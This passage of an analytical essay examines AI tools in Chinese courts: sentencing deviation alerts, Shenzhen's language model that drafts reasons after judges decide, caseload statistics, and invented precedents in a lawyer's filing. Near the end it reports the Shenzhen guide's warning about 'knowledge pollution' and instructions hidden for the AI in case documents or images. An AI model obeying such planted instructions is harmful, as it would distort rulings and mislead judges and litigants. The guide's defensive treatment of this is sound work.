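A duty to consult AI in every case would also be hard to reconcile with the opt-out right in the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion. Narrower duties exist, however. A similar-case search report must state what the judge did with the results, and in the courts Luo describes, judges must justify deviations to their superiors. The press claim is roughly right for those courts but wrong as a description of a national rule.

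### Obeying an alert without believing it

A judge who changes a draft after an alert may still think the alert was wrong. Suppose the judge in the theft case remains convinced that 10 months is right. Changing the sentence takes a minute, but defending it means spending an hour with the division head, and perhaps having a note in the file that someone could later hold against the judge.

If the software predicts 14 months and flags sentences that differ by more than three months, a judge who thinks 10 months is right can avoid the alert by imposing 11. The defendant then spends an extra month in prison, although nobody has persuaded the judge that the defendant deserves it.

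Researchers could use this to tell compliance from trust. Judges who find the software's prediction convincing should move well towards it, to 12 or 13 months, while those who only want to avoid questions should stop at the edge of the permitted range. If a court's sentences began to bunch at exactly three months from the prediction only after it introduced alerts, that would be strong evidence of compliance without trust. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

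Compliance can also make the software look better than it is. The court would record that the judge changed the draft after the alert, and the change would look like a corrected mistake. If developers later train the software on finished judgments, the 11-month sentence will become evidence that thefts like this one deserve more than 10 months.

### What judges do after an alert

There is very little published evidence on how judges respond to these alerts. The closest evidence comes from Jiangxi, where the platform notifies judges when a higher court reverses one of their rulings and lets them object online. According to Papagianneas, the court's report admitted that the lower judges were reluctant to object and that the higher judges disliked them "talking back". Judges who keep quiet about a reversal they disagree with may be just as unwilling to dispute an alert that their superiors can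 see. The comparison is imperfect because an alert comes from software rather than from senior colleagues who have studied the case.

The same report criticized some local courts for hardly using the platform. Avoiding it is a form of resistance, but it is hard to keep up once a court has moved all its files online.

Judges could also try to avoid an alert by changing the information the software uses. In older systems, where judges typed in the facts themselves, this might have been as easy as ticking a different box. Shanghai's software extracts its data from the documents, with more than 400 data points in an average judgment, so a judge would have to reword the draft. Once the second phase of the city's digital court lets judges correct the extracted details, a judge could also stop an alert by changing those details, if the alerts relied on them. No published study shows that judges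 do this.

Judges can also ask a superior before the alert arrives. The Yibin platform lets them request supervision with one click. Superiors can refuse as a safeguard against judges passing on responsibility for a decision, so the court seems to have expected some judges to try.

Some judges probably reject alerts openly, because Shanghai would hardly need a rule for withdrawing poorly rated models if judges called every alert helpful. But Jia doesn't publish the ratings, and a judge who finds an alert unhelpful may still change the draft.

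### The errors and corruption that alerts catch

The best argument for alerts is that they can reveal problems that a judge who sees one case at a time would miss. In Shanghai, people forged vehicle sale contracts and sued for the auction proceeds of number plates belonging to defunct companies. Each lawsuit could look ordinary alone. The courts' software compared cases across the city and found 923 suspected examples. Jia writes that the courts dealt with them according to law, but does not say how many were fraudulent.

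The software also found that some representatives won suspended sentences for their clients far more often than normal. Jia considers this a serious corruption risk, and the system now prompts superiors to check these representatives' cases closely. Bribery would explain the pattern, but so would a lawyer who is very good or who takes mostly minor cases. Jia does not report whether any of these warnings led to a proven case of corruption.

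Only a few Beijing judges gave sentences very different from their colleagues', some of them for several kinds of crime. Wu Yuhao therefore proposes that courts concentrate on these few and respect the discretion of the rest. An alert with a high threshold would do roughly that. It would leave most judges alone, and they would find it harder to dismiss when it did go off.

After an unusual sentence is found, someone still has to check whether it is really out of line. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of how to detect sentencing deviations, used 460,486 judgments to predict sentences and measure how far the actual sentences differed from the predictions. Legal experts then made this check on two of the flagged cases, which is too few to show how often such a detector would be wrong.

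False alarms matter because serious errors are probably rare in drafts. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that the software catches 16 of them but also flags 5 percent of the 980 sound drafts, which is 49. Only about one in four of the 65 alerts would be right, so a judge who gets one would be justified in thinking that it is probably mistaken.

The court would also be justified in wanting someone to check flagged drafts. Reading the 65 flagged drafts would uncover 16 serious errors, compared with one or two on average in 65 drafts chosen at random. But the benefit depends on judges feeling free to keep a draft they have checked and found sound. If they change all 65 to avoid arguing with a superior, they may correct 16 bad rulings, but they will also alter 49 that had no serious errors.

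## Shenzhen's language model: judges decide first and the software writes reasons

On 28 June 2024, Shenzhen's courts launched a system built on a large language model. It mainly writes the legal reasons in a draft after the judge has chosen the result, whereas a deviation alert checks a draft the judge has already written. A judge who uses the system this way has to decide whether the reasons are good enough to sign, rather than whether to accept a recommended outcome.

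### What the system reads and writes

The most detailed public account comes from Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days. In an interview with Yicai (第一财经, 2026), *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, Liu explained that Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and assigned 11 judges to work on it full time, much like product managers at a technology firm. The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, SPC interpretations, published judgments and legal scholarship. At launch, the model was about as large as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The developers have since replaced and extended the underlying models.

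The system reads the complaint, the defendant's reply and the evidence, then summarises the facts and lists the points in dispute. It then suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing. The court thinks these questions are most useful to inexperienced judges. After the hearing, the judge decides what happened, which law applies and who wins, and the system drafts reasons to match those decisions. Since 2026 judges have also been able to ask an AI agent questions about the case file.

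At first the system handled only civil and commercial cases. It now covers more than 90 percent of civil, administrative and criminal case types, according to Wu Lingshan (吴灵珊, 2026) in *从辅助办案到数智原生*, a newspaper report on a white paper the Shenzhen courts published in September 2026.

The Shenzhen guide to AI agents forbids software to offer "judgment suggestions" or one-click conclusions, and tells developers to block requests for them. A person must confirm every key decision before an agent can continue. The guide also warns against judges simply ordering the software to produce a judgment, skipping the findings of fact and the legal reasoning.

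### What Liu and Li found

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe how Shenzhen judges use the model in three steps. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li think this was probably the first time a court anywhere had systematically used a language model to write judicial opinions.

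Liu visited about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them. The group was small and included people who had built the system, and many judges were still learning to use it during those first five months. Liu later helped write the Shenzhen guide and told Yicai that wider use of AI in courts carried little risk and large benefits. This closeness to the project probably explains why Liu could learn so much about the system, but it is also a reason for someone uninvolved to do a second study.

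According to the interviews, many judges resisted the system at first because learning a new way of working took effort. Most changed their minds after trying it and began to use it often. Its memory impressed a senior judge who handled complicated company cases, because even a judge who wrote everything down could overlook a detail.

Judges who specialised in small loans remained uninterested because those cases seldom need elaborate reasoning. Others thought the system was weak in the most complex cases, and one judge found it of little use in both very simple and very complex ones. Some experienced company-law judges disagreed, having already used it to draft reasons in many complex disputes. The judges seem to have assessed the tool by whether it helped with their own work, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms.

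Liu expects the three steps to last at least another ten years because AI cannot yet weigh complicated evidence and decide what happened. Liu also expects judges to keep the decision for themselves however good the software becomes, because they are responsible for their rulings. Liu and Li base their published argument on this responsibility.

The technical reason could soon stop applying, because researchers are already building systems that reverse the order. *JUSTICE* (2026) describes a program that searches for relevant law and cases, forms a preliminary conclusion of its own and then writes the judgment. Its developers added the preliminary conclusion because they thought earlier programs went wrong by starting to write without reaching one.

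Judges' responsibility for their rulings is a better reason for them to decide first, but it proves less than Liu and Li need, because a judge can also take responsibility for a result that software proposed. A judge who trusted the model more than their own first impression might even feel safer letting it go first. Judges in Shenzhen decide first because of the ban on suggested judgments and the software designed to enforce it, both of which a court could change.

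### One claim, three steps

Suppose Gao rents a shop from Ma, pays a deposit of 60,000 yuan and moves out six months before the lease ends. The lease lets the landlord keep the deposit if the tenant leaves early. Gao sues to get it back and shows the court a message from Ma: "Find someone to take over and you can go." Gao found someone, and Ma let the new tenant move in. Ma replies that the message was only a suggestion.

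The system reads the file and lists the disputed points. The list should include whether Ma agreed to release Gao from the lease. If it includes only whether Gao left early, which nobody denies, the judge can catch the mistake by reading the message or listening to Gao at the hearing.

The judge, who has several other cases to finish that day, first decides for Ma because the judge thinks the lease is clear. The model then drafts the reasons, which state that the lease is valid, that the clause on early departure is unambiguous, and that Ma's message "merely expressed a willingness to negotiate". Finally, the judge reads the draft, corrects a date and signs.

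The case goes wrong at the phrase about negotiation, which doesn't fit the fact that Ma let the new tenant in. The phrase sounds like something a court would write, and it dismisses Gao's best evidence in a few words. A judge writing without the software would have had to explain the message, and might have realised while trying that there was no good explanation. The model doesn't provide that check, because its task is to support the result it was given.

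The judge can still catch the error at the third step by opening the message and comparing it with the draft. That takes a minute or two, but the judge has to suspect a problem first, and a well-written paragraph gives little reason to. For this reason, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi argue that courts shouldn't assess AI output by its fluency.

Liu calls the danger an "echo of bias". The model selects information and builds a tidy argument for what the judge already believes, so the judge becomes surer of it. On this view, the problem gets worse as the model gets better at drafting. Liu and Li derived the idea from behavioural science research and then ran an experiment with real judges, which gave mixed evidence. Liu still describes it as a worry without sufficient proof.

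The same system could plausibly also reduce mistakes, because it helps the judge before the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges working alone initially decide 10 of every 100 cases wrongly and discover four of these mistakes while writing their reasons, which leaves six. If the software writes the reasons and judges discover only two of the ten, eight remain, even though the software has fabricated nothing. But if its summary of the file also prevents five of the ten mistakes, judges start with five, discover one and leave four.

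An experiment that tested only the drafting step would miss that benefit, and a study of total errors could hide the harm. Courts could try to keep the benefit and reduce the harm by having the model list the best evidence against the judge's decision before drafting. In Gao's case, the judge would then see Ma's message and the new tenant's arrival side by side.

### Which comes first, the decision or the output?

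Luo describes the opposite order, in which judges start from "recommended outcomes" that an algorithm supplies and then look for precedents to justify them. If that were true of the judges Liu and Li studied, the first of their three steps would only appear to happen.

The two accounts mostly concern different tools. The Jiangsu platform that judges compared to multiple choice drafts a whole judgment from preset templates, including the verdict, so a judge can see a result before reaching one. Shenzhen's system drafts reasons only after the judge has supplied the result. Like the Jiangsu platform, the sentencing software that Wu and Lin studied in Shanghai gave judges a suggestion, in this case a number, before they decided.

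They also concern different stages of a case. Liu and Li's pattern describes how judges and the model write the reasons. By then a Shenzhen judge may already have read the model's summary, adopted its list of disputed points and asked its questions at the hearing. In China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), Judge Fu Luqi said the system found discrepancies between loan agreements, which led to further inquiry and helped resolve a long-running dispute in a single hearing. The software influenced what the judge investigated, although the judge decided the case.

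So in a single Shenzhen case, the software can identify what the dispute is about before the judge does, even though the judge decides who should win before the software writes the reasons. Writing about AI in general, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi similarly argue that summarising evidence or ranking cases affects what judges notice and in what order, although it looks like clerical work.

There is still some disagreement about how far each account extends. Liu and Li call their pattern typical, but their evidence comes from one city. Luo writes about judges in smart courts generally and doesn't link the claim about recommended outcomes to a particular court or program. Liu and Li have better evidence for the place they describe because they identify the court and the tool, but their findings can't show that Luo is wrong about Jiangsu.

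A Shenzhen judge who can't decide between Gao and Ma could still get something close to a recommendation by entering a win for Ma, reading the reasons, then entering a win for Gao and seeing which draft is more convincing. Each step would comply with the rule that the judge decides first. There is no published evidence that judges do this, but the system records its analysis and the judge's decisions, so the court could count how often a judge entered a second result after reading reasons for the first.

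Both accounts also raise the concern that the reasons come after the result. In Luo's version, the judge finds support for a result the software supplies, while in Shenzhen the software finds support for what the judge has decided. The same thing happens when a judge searches past cases only for rulings that agree.

### More cases per judge

The system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026 and more than 700,000 by the end of August. Wu Lingshan reports that by then it had helped draft 678,000 documents and assisted with 269,000 hearings. The SPC has added its functions to the national platform, and 第一现场's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports a trial in 23 courts across 11 provinces.

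The courts' best-known figure is 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, adds that the 2025 figure was 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The increase from 495 to 744 is 50 percent. If judges' hours stayed the same, the average case took about a third less time, not half.

The starting point is also uncertain. China Daily reported in January 2025 that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges who each averaged nearly 600 cases a year. A rise from 600 to 744 would be 24 percent. The courts concluded 773,828 cases in 2025, which at 744 cases per judge implies about 1,040 judges. With 1,173 judges, the average would be 660. The two sources may have counted different cases or different judges, and that difference alone could account for half of the reported gain.

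The increase, whatever its size, has several possible causes. The Supreme People's Court reports that courts across the country concluded 8.9 percent more cases in 2025, mostly without Shenzhen's system. The Shenzhen courts also credit better case management, more specialised trial teams and efforts to motivate staff. A fair test would compare similar judges with and without the system in the same months.

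Even if the software caused the whole increase, the court's average number of closed cases wouldn't measure how much judges trust it. One judge might close 744 cases by checking every draft against the evidence, which is faster than writing from scratch. Another might close the same number by signing drafts after a glance. A third might hardly use the system and close more cases than either because they specialise in small loans.

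The usage figures have a similar weakness. China Daily reported that judges had used the system in 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases. But the courts say it gave "deep" assistance in 700,000 cases over 26 months, fewer than the number of cases they concluded in 2025 alone. The count of concluded cases may include enforcement matters that need no reasoned judgment. Many of the cases in the 95 percent also probably involved only light use, such as an automatic check at filing.

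The courts report that the rate of appeals fell by 48 percent and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65 percent. These results are more encouraging than the gains in speed, because careless drafting should have raised both rates, but they have the same mixture of causes. Clearer reasons might also persuade a losing party not to appeal against a wrong decision. The Intermediate People's Court and the district courts below it both use the system, so the judges who hear an appeal may be reading the file with the same model's help.

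### From irrelevant cases to invented ones

A model that works from the case's own file avoids much of what made the early similar-case lists irrelevant. It uses the defendant's reply as well as the complaint, so it can identify that the parties disagree about a landlord's consent rather than a date. The judges Liu met complained that the output was unnecessary in easy cases or too weak in the hardest ones, but not that it concerned some other dispute. This suggests improvement, though no study has measured it by asking judges the same questions before and after the change.

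The newer worry is that the output may be false, because a language model can invent a case that fits perfectly. The older lists could include irrelevant cases, but those cases were real, and a judge could dismiss one after reading a page or two.

A judge in Yichang, Hubei, found several versions of this problem in one lawyer's filing. Pang Zheng and Li Yun (庞正、李云, 2026) report in *案号是假的，案例是错的，律师竟用AI案例提交法院，被当庭训诫* that the lawyer had submitted past cases and legal texts in a dispute over goods sold as medicine. One case was real and had a working web address, but the summary of the court's decision was invented. Another had a case number that did not exist. A third case number belonged to a judgment about an unrelated cybercrime offence. The filing also contained an altered SPC interpretation and made-up provisions from a government notice. The lawyer explained that an assistant had collected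 the material with AI and nobody had fully checked it. The judge reprimanded the lawyer in court.

The first of these fakes is the most troublesome for a busy judge. Looking up the number or following the link would have confirmed that the case existed, but the judge would have had to read the judgment to discover that the court never said what the summary claimed.

There appears to be no Chinese survey of how often judges encounter such material, but South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed judges in civil, family and administrative cases in October 2026. It found that 81 percent had come across precedents invented by AI, according to Kim Ju-young (김주영, 2026) in *판사 81% "AI가 만든 '가짜 판례' 경험"*. The figure counts judges who had seen at least one, so it doesn't give the share of cases affected. China's rate could differ, particularly because Chinese lawyers have less reason to cite precedents.

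Liu thinks Shenzhen's own system is very unlikely to invent facts in its drafts. The system looks up the law in an authoritative database before it writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and many judges told Liu that it hardly ever invents statutes. Liu adds that the task is easier in China because past cases can't appear in a judgment's reasons, but this is an overstatement because judges may cite Guiding Cases in their reasons.

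The parties' filings can also mislead the system, even if its database is reliable. If a model had been given the Yichang lawyer's papers as part of the case file, it might have treated the altered interpretation as genuine. The Shenzhen guide calls this "knowledge pollution" and recommends software that detects false law in the parties' papers and warns the judge. It also describes a more deliberate attack, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a document or image that might look normal to a judge reading it on paper.

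Judges who use public chatbots have fewer protections. Liu told Yicai that many judges, in China and elsewhere, privately use commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which risks invented content and leaked case details. Liu's remedy is to give them a safer system inside the court. Liu doesn't estimate how many judges do this, and official access to a model is weak evidence that judges use it. Shenzhen began offering DeepSeek to its districts and departments in February 2025, according to a Hong Kong legislature fact sheet (2025), but this doesn't show that any judge used it on a case.

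Caixin's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025), the best-known survey, reports that 88 percent of 404 legal professionals in mainland China used AI at work. The published breakdown covers lawyers, trainees and company legal staff, but gives no figure for judges. The SPC launched its own legal language model, Faxin, in late 2024, but there seem to be no published interviews or questionnaires on whether judges trust it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes AI training in Chinese criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic, so judges may be learning which answers to doubt mostly from experience.

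*Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, a senior judge at the SPC, warned in September 2025 of bias, a lack of transparency and leaks of private information when courts use AI. A court vice-president told Liu Zhuang that AI might make strong judges stronger, because those who used it well would finish cases faster and the rest would look slow by comparison. If courts rank judges by cases closed, a judge who distrusts the drafts may come under pressure to use them anyway.

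It would be most useful to know how much of the drafted text judges change, but that figure is missing. China Daily reported that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. If that time includes the judge's review, the judge can barely read a long draft once, let alone check it against the case file. If it covers only the drafting, the figure leaves out the review, when judges are supposed to catch mistakes.

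Shenzhen's courts could find out how closely judges read the drafts by comparing each draft with the judgment issued. They could find drafts with a clear error, such as citing the wrong article of a law or misdescribing a message like Ma's, and count how many of those errors remained when the judge signed. The percentage of words changed would be less informative, because a judge who changes almost nothing may have read a good draft closely or skimmed a bad one.
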